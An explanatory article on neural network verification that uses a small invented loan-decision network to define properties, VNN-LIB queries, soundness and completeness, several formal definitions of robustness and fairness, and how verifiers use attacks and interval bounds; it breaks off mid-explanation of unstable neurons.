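# Robustness and fairness as properties checked by neural network verifiers

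## What does it mean to verify a property of a neural network?

Neural network verification applies mathematical proof to trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precise statement about how its outputs must behave on some set of inputs. It then proves that the statement holds for every input in the set, finds an input for which it fails, or stops without an answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, while their own tool handled networks with 300 neurons. Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools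 and test networks with up to 138 million parameters.

Developers need proofs about a neural network's behavior because nobody writes down the rule it follows. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until it does well on a finite set of examples, and developers then rely on it to do equally well on new inputs. It often does, but even slight changes to an input can produce unexpected, wrong outputs.

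Most work on neural network verification concerns robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input don't change the network's decision. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls it the most studied property. Verifiers can also check fairness, in the sense that changing a protected attribute such as gender doesn't change the decision. Both are special cases of one general notion, which can be explained using a network small enough to compute by hand.

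### A network for loan decisions

A feed-forward network does simple arithmetic in layers. Numbers enter at the input layer. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), applies an activation function to the sum, and passes the result to the following layer. The neurons discussed here mostly use the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts after training, when these no longer change, so the verifier can treat the network as a mathematical function.

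The last layer of a classifier produces a numerical score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Real classifiers can be very small. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verified satellite fault-detection networks that have one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons and choose among four classes: no anomaly, or an anomaly at one of three levels of urgency.

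The following network, invented for illustration, is smaller still. It decides on loans from three inputs: the applicant's income x and debt d, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a protected attribute s, which is either 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons and one score:

h1 = ReLU(2x − d)

h2 = ReLU(x − d + 0.2s)

score = h1 − h2

The network approves the loan when the score is at least 0.25. This rule is equivalent to adding a "reject" output that always equals 0.25 and choosing the output with the higher score, with ties going to approval.

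Take an applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and s = 0. The first neuron computes 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the second computes 0.6 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the applicant gets the loan. The protected attribute s has its own weight in the second neuron, so it can affect the score, but it is not obvious from the formulas whether it ever changes a decision.

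### Properties and counterexamples

A property consists of a set of permitted inputs and a condition that the network's outputs must meet on all of them. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) represents a property as an input set X and an output set Y. The network satisfies the property if its output lies in Y for every input in X. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. Longuet and colleagues express the same idea in program verification terms, with a pre-condition on the input and a post-condition on the output.

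Suppose the lender wants every applicant with an income of at least 0.6 to get a loan, whatever their debt or value of s. The input set contains every applicant with x between 0.6 and 1, d between 0 and 1, and s equal to 0 or 1. The output condition is that the score is at least 0.25. A single counterexample is enough to refute this property. An applicant with income 0.6, debt 1 and s = 0 gets h1 = 0.2 and, because x − d is negative, h2 = 0. The resulting score is 0.2, which is below the required 0.25.

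If the lender raises the income floor to 0.625, the property becomes true, and a short argument proves it. With an income of at least 0.625 and a debt of at most 1, 2x − d is at least 0.25, so h1 is always positive. That leaves two cases, because h2 is either zero or positive. If h2 is zero, the score equals 2x − d, which is at least 0.25. If h2 is positive, the debt cancels out of the subtraction, so the score equals x − 0.2s, which is at least 0.425. This proves the property for infinitely many applicants without running the network on any of them.

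Testing a network on sample inputs cannot prove that a property holds for every input. If the lender sets the floor at 0.6249 instead, the property is false again, since an applicant with income 0.6249, debt 1 and s = 0 scores 0.2498. But the rejected applicants now fill only a triangle in one corner of the input set, about one part in 37 million of its area. A tester who draws a million applicants at random from that set has roughly a 97 per cent chance of seeing every one of them approved. The same tests would also pass with the floor at 0.625, where the property is true, so they barely help the lender tell the two cases apart. Trying every input is impractical too, because the single-precision format has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, which makes some 10^18 combinations of income and debt. An image classifier would have far more combinations, since it has thousands of inputs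 and this network has only three.

A verification method from 2016 replaced the continuous region around an input with a finite set of points. Katz and colleagues objected that its guarantees depend on the assumption that those points represent the whole region, when there may be irregularities between them. However, a single input that violates the property is enough to disprove it, however that input was found. Several of the tools in VNN-COMP therefore search quickly for violations first and attempt a proof only if they find none.

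### Rules for aircraft, and outputs that must not fall

The definition is not limited to robustness and fairness. One of the field's standard test cases is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of impending collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five inputs, which describe the movement of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. These range from "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can hold its course, to a strong turn. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

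One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. The input set is a range of encounters with that geometry, and the output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores. The property expresses common sense about flying as inequalities, and their verifier proved it for all 42 networks they tested.

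Monotonicity requires an output to move in only one direction as a given input grows. Boetius and Leue note that applications from medicine to aviation require monotonicity, and the VNN-COMP benchmarks include networks for database systems whose estimates must rise when a certain input rises. The property compares two runs of the same network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

The loan network violates the property that its score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. With s = 1 and a debt of 0.2, an applicant with no income gets h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, so the score is 0. If income rises to 0.1, h1 is still 0 but h2 grows to 0.1, and the score drops to −0.1.

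However, neither applicant gets a loan, and the network does satisfy a closely related property: a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection. This holds because every approved applicant has a positive h1, and extra income raises the score whenever h1 is positive. The drop in score is harmless if the lender uses the score only to approve or reject applicants, but it is a defect if the lender also uses the score to set the interest rate. A verifier checks only the property it is given, so the person who writes the property has to choose between the two.

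### From a property to a query

A property is a claim about every input in a set. Verifiers look for a single input in the set that violates the output condition. Hadad and colleagues state the problem this way too. The user supplies an "unsafe" output condition, and the answer is yes if no permitted input produces an output that meets it. The VNN-COMP rules likewise treat each specification as the definition of a counterexample.

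The terms "sat" and "unsat" come from constraint solving. A constraint solver receives a list of conditions and searches for values that meet all of them. If such values exist, the list is satisfiable and the solver prints "sat". If the solver can prove that none exist, the list is unsatisfiable and it prints "unsat". A verifier works with three groups of conditions: the input lies in the permitted set, the output is what the network computes from that input, and the output breaks the requirement. An "unsat" result therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

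Searching for violations has a practical advantage, because a "sat" comes with evidence that anyone can check by running the reported input through the network. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one, or rules one out, quickly in every case. An "unsat" comes with no such evidence, so the user has to rely on the tool's reasoning, which can contain errors. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal of the competition is for tools to deliver a proof with every "unsat".

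Verifiers commonly read the network from a file in ONNX, a general format for trained models, and the property from a second file in VNN-LIB, the field's standard format for properties. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the property with the income floor of 0.625 looks like this:

```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.625))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
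(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (== X[2] 0.0) (== X[2] 1.0)))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.25))
```

A complete file also begins with a line giving the version number. The first line shown here declares a network named "loan". The query doesn't contain the network's weights, so the user links the name to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this separation is deliberate because it lets the verifier work on the same model file that is later deployed.

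The second line declares a list of three inputs, X. Counting starts at zero, so X[0] is the income, X[1] the debt and X[2] the protected attribute. The third line declares the single output Y, the score. The word "real" allows the tool to calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, although a computer rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues require whoever writes a query to give this permission explicitly, because rounding can make the result wrong for the network as it actually runs.

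Each "assert" line then adds one condition, with the comparison sign written first, so (>= X[0] 0.625) means the income is at least 0.625. The first two of these lines set the range of the income, and the next two set the range of the debt. The line with "or" allows the protected attribute to be only 0 or 1. The last line describes the violation, a score below 0.25. For this query, a correct verifier prints "unsat".

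A small error in such a file can change what the tool checks. If the last line used "<=" instead of "<", the applicant with income 0.625, debt 1 and s = 0 would meet every condition, because the score is exactly 0.25. The tool would print "sat" and report an approved applicant as a violation. The distinction has caused trouble in practice. Agate, one of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026, could not read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

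Version 1.0 had only the "assert" lines and relied on a naming convention, with X0, X1 and so on for inputs and Y0 onwards for outputs. It lacked a formal grammar, and developers wrote parsers that accepted incompatible variants of the format. It also assumed one network with one input and one output, which made it awkward to state properties that compare two runs. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and by the following summer every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP came in both versions.

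### What yes, no and unknown allow a user to conclude

A verifier can answer yes (the property holds, "unsat"), no (a counterexample exists, "sat") or unknown (it established neither, or ran out of time). How useful these answers are depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. It is sound if it answers yes only when the property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives much the same definitions, in which a sound method declares only true properties true and a complete method declares every true property true.

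A tool can be sound without being complete. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A more realistic example is a tool that computes bounds for each neuron separately. For the loan property with the floor at 0.625, it would find that h1 is at least 0.25 and h2 is at most 1.2, and conclude only that the score is at least −0.95. This is too weak to prove approval, so the tool has to answer "unknown" even though the property is true. No applicant has both the lowest h1 and the highest h2, but bounds computed one neuron at a time cannot capture this. *FAME* (2026) describes this situation as a "don't know" state, in which the bounds are too loose to prove a true property.

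SobolBox, another entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, is unsound by design. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and prints "unsat" if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Longuet and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier that is complete on their ten-neuron ReLU networks, and every query ended in a yes or a no.

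Boetius and Leue use "sound" and "complete" slightly differently. They call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds exactly when it does, and complete if it always terminates. A tool that stops with "unknown" on a true property is incomplete in the common usage, though it may be sound. By Boetius and Leue's definitions, the same tool is not sound, though it may be complete. A tool that always stops with the correct yes or no is sound and complete in both usages.

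If a sound verifier reports that a property holds, then it holds for every input in the stated set. The result does not cover inputs outside that set, so the proof for incomes of 0.625 and above gives the lender no information about anyone who earns less.

A "no" from a verifier establishes that at least one violation exists, but not how common violations are. The fault may also lie in the property rather than the network. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. They found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which may have been a turn. They also found a counterexample to a rule about which advisories may follow a "weak left". It confirmed a discrepancy that simulations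 had already shown, and the planned remedy was retraining.

We can't conclude anything about a network from the answer "unknown". Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu property on 45 networks. They got a yes for 41, after about four and a half days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four, which may also satisfy the property. Accordingly, VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct yes or no and none for an unknown, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

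## What exactly do robustness and fairness require of a network?

Robustness and fairness are harder to define formally than they sound, because the most obvious formula for "robust everywhere" excludes every useful classifier. In the formulas below, p and q are complete inputs, such as applicants or images, and N(p) is network N's decision on p.

### Robustness around one input

Defining robustness requires a measure of how far apart two inputs are. A common choice is the L∞ ("L infinity") distance, written ‖p − q‖∞, which Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) define in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* as the largest difference in any single coordinate. For example, an applicant with income 0.60 and debt 0.40 is at distance 0.03 from one with income 0.61 and debt 0.43, because the incomes differ by 0.01 and the debts by 0.03. The inputs within distance ε of p form a box in which each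 coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others. This suits verifiers because a box is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate.

Local robustness at an input p means:

for every q: if ‖p − q‖∞ ≤ ε, then N(q) = N(p)

In words, every input within distance ε of p must get the same decision as p. The user chooses p and ε in advance, so q is the only unknown.

The loan applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and s = 0 scores 0.6. The neighbour with the lowest score earns ε less and owes ε more. Working out that neighbour's score shows that the network is locally robust at this applicant for every ε up to about 0.183. It is not robust there at ε = 0.19, because the network refuses an applicant with income 0.41 and debt 0.59, who scores only 0.23.

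Local robustness doesn't require the network to be correct, so a network that wrongly refuses p and all its neighbours is still locally robust at p. Researchers who want a single figure for a network therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which it is provably robust.

Choosing ε is also a problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the suitable value varies from input to input. An input deep inside the region of one class should withstand large changes, but for an input close to a border between classes, even a tiny ε may be acceptable. They also note that a proof at one input may not hold at unchecked inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, argue that checking more inputs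 has limited value, because an image has so many dimensions that no practical number of small boxes covers the space.

### The same decision whatever the protected attribute

For fairness it helps to split an input into the protected attribute s and everything else, u. In the loan network, u consists of income and debt. Individual fairness for one person (u, s) means:

for every value t of the protected attribute: N(u, t) = N(u, s)

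Fairness requires that a given person would get the same decision with any other value of the protected attribute, whether that decision is an approval or a refusal.

The lender can check this without a verifier by running the network once for each value of the attribute and comparing the results. The applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 scores 0.6 with s = 0 and 0.4 with s = 1, so the network approves the loan either way. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.1 scores 0.3 with s = 0 and 0.1 with s = 1, so the network approves the loan when s = 0 and refuses it when s = 1.

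The hard question is whether the same holds for everybody:

for every u and all values s and t: N(u, s) = N(u, t)

In words, any two people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024), which introduces a fairness verifier of the same name, uses this exact form. One counterexample, the applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.1, is enough to show that the loan network violates this property. Proving that a network satisfies it requires covering every possible u.

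Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and experience from 0 to 5 years. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs that differ only in gender, and a computer can run the network on all of them. One pair is a counterexample, because the network accepts the woman and rejects the man when both have an interview score of 1 and three years of experience. The loan network has far too many possible applicants to check this way.

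The same definition works for an attribute with more than two values. The user can compare people two at a time, or compare a whole set of otherwise identical people, one for each value, as Boetius and Leue do. They also note that a network trivially satisfies the exact form if it never receives the attribute, which doesn't make it fair in practice.

A local robustness check with a small ε cannot test for this property. Since s is either 0 or 1, two applicants with different values of s are at least 1 apart, so a check with ε below 1 never compares them. Raising ε to 1 doesn't help, because the box then contains every applicant and the network would have to treat them all alike. Kim and colleagues describe such a classifier as practically useless.

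The exact form has a limitation of its own. Individual fairness rests on the idea that similar people should get similar treatment, and real applicants rarely match in every other feature. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give a more tolerant form:

for all u and v, and all values s ≠ t: if ‖u − v‖∞ ≤ ε, then N(u, s) = N(v, t)

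Here two people with different values of the protected attribute must get the same decision even if their other features differ by up to ε each. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) allows a separate tolerance for each feature, and setting the tolerance of every unprotected feature to zero gives the exact form. Its general condition also applies to similar people with the same value of the protected attribute, which makes it partly a robustness requirement.

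### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Extending local robustness to the whole input space seems just as simple:

for all p and q: if ‖p − q‖∞ ≤ ε, then N(p) = N(q)

In words, any two nearby inputs must get the same decision, wherever they lie. The loan network violates this. With s = 0 and a debt of 0.1, its score equals the income whenever the income is at least 0.1. It approves an applicant with income 0.26 and refuses one with 0.24, although their incomes differ by only 0.02. A smaller ε does not remove the violation, since incomes of 0.2501 and 0.2499 also get different decisions.

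The same happens with any network that approves one applicant and refuses another, provided a continuous path of permitted inputs connects the two. The path can be split into steps no longer than ε. Because it starts at an approval and ends at a refusal, at least one step has an approval at one end and a refusal at the other, and those two inputs are a counterexample. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this result for real-valued features, any ε and any classifier that uses at least two classes. On a connected input space, therefore, only networks that give every input the same decision have plain global robustness.

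The argument fails when the input space has gaps. The loan network's inputs form two separate sheets, one for s = 0 and one for s = 1. A network that approves everyone on one sheet and refuses everyone on the other has plain global robustness for every ε below 1, but it discriminates as much as a network can. A network that approves exactly the applicants with an income of at least 0.25 satisfies exact fairness but fails plain global robustness, so neither property implies the other.

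Izza and Marques-Silva prove that every classifier has some input at which it is not locally robust. They therefore consider it a mistake to call a network robust after checking inputs sampled from a dataset, as VNN-COMP does. A classifier called robust on this basis, they write, is "guaranteed not to be so". Their objection is right for claims about a whole network. But a proof of local robustness at a stated input remains valid whatever the network does elsewhere, and it can still be useful to know how many realistic inputs have such a proof.

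Tolerant fairness has the same problem as plain global robustness. Suppose the lender deletes the term 0.2s from the second neuron, so that the protected attribute s no longer affects the network's decisions. The network still approves an applicant with income 0.26, debt 0.1 and s = 0, and refuses one with income 0.24, debt 0.1 and s = 1. This pair still violates tolerant fairness at ε = 0.02.

No redesign of the network avoids this. Suppose two people share the protected attribute value s, and their other features, u and v, are within ε of each other. Let t be a different value of the protected attribute. Tolerant fairness requires the network to give (u, s) and (v, t) the same decision, because they are close and their protected attributes differ. For the same reasons, (v, t) and (v, s) must get the same decision. So (u, s) and (v, s) must also get the same decision, which is plain global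 robustness within the group that has value s. If the other features can vary continuously, everyone must then get the same decision.

The exact form avoids this problem because it changes only the protected attribute. No series of such changes can turn an income of 0.26 into 0.24, so a network can have a boundary between those incomes and still satisfy the property, as the loan network does without the 0.2s term.

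### Repairs and what they give up

Researchers have weakened plain global robustness in several ways, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition. When a verifier reports that a network is globally robust, the meaning of that result therefore depends on which version it checked.

**A limit on how far scores may move.** Katz and colleagues require scores, and not decisions, to stay close. With N_i(p) for the score of class i, the condition is:

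for all p and q: if ‖p − q‖∞ ≤ ε, then |N_i(p) − N_i(q)| ≤ δ for every class i

This property requires that changing the input by at most ε changes each score by at most δ. Their paper swaps ε and δ and uses a strict inequality. The property can hold even at a boundary between classes, because a score can pass through the threshold gradually.

For the loan network, the right δ follows from looking at which neurons are positive while s stays fixed:

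- If both are positive, the score is x − 0.2s, so it moves by at most ε.
- If only h1 is positive, the score is 2x − d. Income can contribute 2ε and debt another ε, which makes 3ε.
- If only h2 is positive, the score is −(x − d + 0.2s), which moves by at most 2ε.
- If neither is positive, the score stays at zero.

The score has no jumps where these cases meet, so it never moves by more than 3ε. At ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.06, and some applicants' scores move by that much. With s = 0, an income of 0.50 and a debt of 0.80 give a score of 0.20, while an income of 0.52 and a debt of 0.78 give 0.26. Adding the largest movements of the two neurons separately would give a weaker limit of 5ε.

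The loan network therefore satisfies this definition with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.06, yet it still approves an income of 0.26 and refuses one of 0.24. The definition does not require the decision to stay the same. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object to it for this reason, as do Izza and Marques-Silva.

The limit makes more sense where the user cares about the output as a number. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should not lead to drastically different control actions. The paper applies the limit to one chosen output. A lender who uses the score to set interest rates would have a similar reason to want the limit.

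Katz and colleagues also propose a local version, which fixes an input p and limits how much the network's scores for nearby inputs may differ from its scores for p. They tested it at five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, counting inputs within a distance of 0.018 as nearby. A score limit of 0.01 held at three of the inputs, and a limit of 0.03 held at all five.

A limit on how far the score can move protects decisions when the score is far enough from the threshold. If changes of up to 0.02 in income and debt move the score by at most 0.06, any applicant whose score is more than 0.06 from the threshold of 0.25 keeps the same decision. Only decisions for applicants with scores from 0.19 to 0.31 could change.

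Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turn such a band into an additional class, written ⊥, which means "not robust here". Their condition is:

for all p and q: if ‖p − q‖ ≤ ε, then N(p) = N(q), or N(p) = ⊥, or N(q) = ⊥

Put in words, two nearby inputs never get two different ordinary classes. The formula has no ∞ because the definition works with any distance.

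Building such a network starts with computing a Lipschitz bound for each output, a number K that limits how fast the output's score can change. K is 3 for the loan score and 0 for the constant "reject" output of 0.25. The class ⊥ then gets a score equal to the runner-up's score plus ε times the sum of the winner's K and the runner-up's K. For an applicant whom the original network approves, this is 0.25 + 3ε. With ε = 0.02, the new network approves only applicants who score above 0.31.

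Leino and colleagues prove that whenever their network outputs an ordinary class, the original network outputs the same class and is locally robust at that input. They also prove that a band built for ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. This works in the loan network because two applicants on opposite sides of a band from 0.22 to 0.28 have scores more than 0.06 apart, so they cannot be within 0.02 of each other.

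This leaves some applicants without a decision. With s = 0, the band from 0.19 to 0.31 covers 7.5 per cent of all combinations of income and debt, and the narrower one covers half of that. Some of these applicants are safe anyway. An income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.1 give a score of 0.3, which lies inside the wider band, but the score there moves only as much as the income does, so without the band the applicant and every neighbour within 0.02 would be approved.

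Leino and colleagues acknowledge that a network can satisfy their definition of global robustness by answering ⊥ on every input, so a proof that a network meets it has to be reported with the network's accuracy. They want the network to answer ⊥ only on inputs unlike any real data.

**A confidence threshold.** Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the original classes and exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. They measure confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next highest. With ‖p − q‖∞ ≤ ε as the permitted change, their condition for a chosen class c is:

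for all p and q: if ‖p − q‖∞ ≤ ε, N(p) = c and the gap at p is at least δ, then N(q) = c

In words, no small change can overturn a sufficiently confident decision in favour of c. The goal is then to find the smallest δ for which this holds. For approvals by the loan network at ε = 0.02, that δ is exactly 0.06.

Their definition also covers other kinds of change, such as making an image brighter or blacking out part of it. In a targeted version, the user names one class that the network must not assign to the changed input, since a designer might accept a dog being misclassified as a cat but not as a truck. Both versions apply to all possible images, including meaningless noise, because there is generally no formal description of which images are meaningful.

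Athavale and colleagues measure confidence differently in their 2024 paper. They use softmax, a function that takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the sum of those exponentials. This gives each class a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The largest is the confidence, conf(p), and for a threshold κ the condition is:

for all p and q: if ‖p − q‖∞ ≤ ε and conf(p) > κ, then N(p) = N(q)

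An input that the network classifies with confidence above κ must have no close neighbour that the network puts in another class, however unsure the network is about the neighbour. The same paper adds the confidence condition to tolerant fairness, which compares two people with different protected attributes and similar values of everything else.

Two years later, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, called this definition asymmetric and judged it too strict for many networks. Their symmetric version adds the condition conf(q) > κ, so a pair of inputs counts as a violation only if the network classifies both confidently and differently. Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with 95 per cent confidence, but as a cat with 60 per cent confidence after a few pixels are changed. If the threshold κ is 80 per cent,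 this pair violates the asymmetric definition but not the symmetric one.

Every network that satisfies the asymmetric definition also satisfies the symmetric one with the same ε and κ. The reverse is false, and the paper gives a one-input classifier as a counterexample. The classifier chooses class 0 for inputs from 0 upwards and class 1 for negative inputs, and its confidence reaches 75 per cent at about 1.1 and −1.1. Confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric definition holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric definition fails because the confident input 1.1 is within 1.5 of −0.4, which belongs to the other class.

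The symmetric version does not protect against changes that turn a confident correct answer into a low-confidence wrong one. This is acceptable if the system rejects low-confidence answers or passes them to a person. If an extra class ⊥ then replaces every answer with confidence of at most κ, the condition becomes the same as that of Leino and colleagues.

The effect of a softmax threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. The loan network's highest possible score is 1, which is 0.75 above the "reject" output and gives a confidence of about 68 per cent. At κ = 0.7, the network satisfies both definitions for any ε, but only because no applicant reaches the threshold.

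Multiplying both outputs by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but can change the verifier's result. At κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.02, the original network satisfies the asymmetric definition, but the rescaled network violates it. The rescaled network now approves an applicant with income 0.50, debt 0.70 and s = 0 with 62 per cent confidence, while it refuses a neighbour with income 0.48 and debt 0.72.

A confidence threshold is harder to justify for fairness than for robustness. In the loan network, changing s moves the score by at most 0.2, so whenever the change flips a decision, both scores lie within 0.2 of the decision threshold and both confidences are below 55 per cent. The network therefore passes a check of exact fairness with a confidence threshold of κ = 0.55, even though it approves some applicants and refuses others who differ from them only in s. Robustness has to exempt borderline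 cases because every useful classifier has them. That reason does not apply to exact fairness, where the exemption leaves out the applicants whose decisions a moderate bias can change.

Another approach divides the inputs into groups that share the same categorical features, such as type of employment, and compares people only within a group. Athavale and colleagues attribute this approach to CertiFair and one other earlier fairness verifier, and say it is meant to avoid comparisons across a decision boundary.

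But the boundary argument also applies inside each group. If numerical features vary continuously within a group and the tolerance is above zero, the group passes only if everyone in it gets the same decision. If a network passed in every group, its decisions could not depend on income or debt. Athavale and colleagues conclude that the approach cannot handle robustness, where continuous inputs must be able to change the class. The approach also misses violations between people in different groups.

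Khedr and Shoukry report the percentage of groups without a counterexample, so a boundary inside one group does not affect the result for the others. This difficulty does not arise with exact fairness, where the groups only divide up the work.

Finally, some researchers no longer require the condition to hold for every input. *gRoMA* (2023) computes a probabilistic score, on the grounds that a system can be robust enough if harmful inputs are sufficiently unlikely, so a good score does not rule out counterexamples.

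### The definitions side by side

Local robustness and fairness for one person start from a known input, so running the network on one more input can reveal a violation. The other definitions are properties of pairs of inputs, called 2-safety properties. A counterexample to one of these must include both inputs, because neither is enough to demonstrate a violation by itself.

| Definition | What it ranges over | Inputs compared | Counterexample |
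|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | All inputs within ε of one given input | One new input with the given one | A neighbour with a different decision |
| Individual fairness, one person | All values of that person's protected attribute | One run per value | The same person with another value and another decision |
| Individual fairness, everybody, exact | All people and all values of the protected attribute | Two | Two people who differ only in the protected attribute and get different decisions |
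| Individual fairness, everybody, tolerant | All pairs with different protected attributes and other features within ε | Two | Two such people with different decisions |
| Plain global robustness | All pairs within ε | Two | Two neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary |
| Global robustness with a score limit | All pairs within ε | Two | Two neighbours with a score that differs by more than δ |
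| Global robustness with an extra class | All pairs within ε | Two | Two neighbours with different classes, neither of them ⊥ |
| Global robustness, asymmetric threshold | All pairs within ε | Two | Two neighbours with different classes, at least one with confidence above κ |
| Global robustness, symmetric threshold | All pairs within ε | Two | Two neighbours with different classes, both with confidence above κ |
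| Comparison within categories | All similar pairs that share the same categorical features | Two | Two similar people in one group with different decisions |

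## How does a verifier arrive at yes, no or unknown?

A verifier might be asked whether the network approves everyone within ε of the loan applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and s = 0, who scores 0.6. If ε is small, s stays at 0 and only income and debt can change, so the permitted inputs form a square. A counterexample is any point in the square with a score below 0.25. A modern tool typically starts with an attack, which is a quick search for a counterexample. If the attack fails, the tool computes bounds on the score, and if the bounds are too loose, it splits the question into smaller ones.

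### The attack

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the same calculations as training. Training works out how the network's error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights. PGD keeps the weights fixed, works out how the score changes with each input, and moves the inputs in the direction that lowers the score. If a step leaves the permitted set, PGD projects the result back to the nearest permitted point. In a box, this means resetting any coordinate that has passed its limit to that limit.

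With ε = 0.2, income ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and debt from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the attack starts at a random point, income 0.55 and debt 0.5, and moves in steps of 0.1. Both neurons are positive there, so the score is (2x − d) − (x − d) = x, which depends only on income, so the attack lowers income to 0.45. Now x − d is negative, the second neuron outputs zero, and the score is 2x − d = 0.4. The attack next lowers income to 0.35 and raises debt to 0.6, and the projection raises income to 0.4. The applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.6 scores 0.2, so the network refuses the loan and the verifier returns no.

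If the attack starts at income 0.7 and debt 0.25, it gets stuck at a score of 0.4. The income falls to its limit of 0.4, but the debt never moves because it has no effect on the score in that part of the square. The same happens from every starting point with a debt below 0.4, which is half of the square. Tools therefore restart the attack many times from random points. Ten restarts would all fail here about once in a thousand runs. Ladner and colleagues report that when the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of image classifiers for VNN-COMP, it ran PGD for 100 steps with 1,000 restarts to screen out images with easily found counterexamples.

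Failing to find a counterexample, even after many restarts of an attack, does not prove that none exists. The same team designed another benchmark, SoundnessBench, to contain counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. For the loan applicant at ε = 0.1 or 0.15, the attack fails because there is no counterexample, but the tool can only establish this by computing bounds.

### Bounds on the score

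The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network one neuron at a time. With ε = 0.1, income lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and debt between 0.3 and 0.5. The inputs to the two ReLUs then have these limits:

2x − d is at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1

x − d is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

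Neither neuron's value goes below zero, so ReLU changes nothing, and the score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Because this is below 0.25, the tool cannot return yes. Like the income floor of 0.625, this bound combines values that no applicant has together. It uses a debt of 0.5 in the first neuron and 0.3 in the second.

Cutting the square into quarters helps because the debt values that interval arithmetic uses for the two neurons can then differ less. It now gives a score of at least 0.3 in two quarters and at least 0.4 in the other two, which proves the property.

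A tool can avoid the cutting by keeping the formulas instead of replacing them with numbers. Since neither ReLU receives a negative input anywhere in the square, h1 = 2x − d and h2 = x − d. Subtracting h2 from h1 cancels the debt and leaves score = x. The lowest income in the square is 0.5, so the answer is yes after a single calculation.

This works as long as every neuron's input stays on one side of zero. With ε = 0.15, income ranges from 0.45 to 0.75 and debt from 0.25 to 0.55, so x − d ranges from −0.1 to 0.5. The second neuron is now unstable, meaning its input can be negative or positive, so no single linear formula describes its output. Interval arithmetic guarantees only that the score is at least −0.15.

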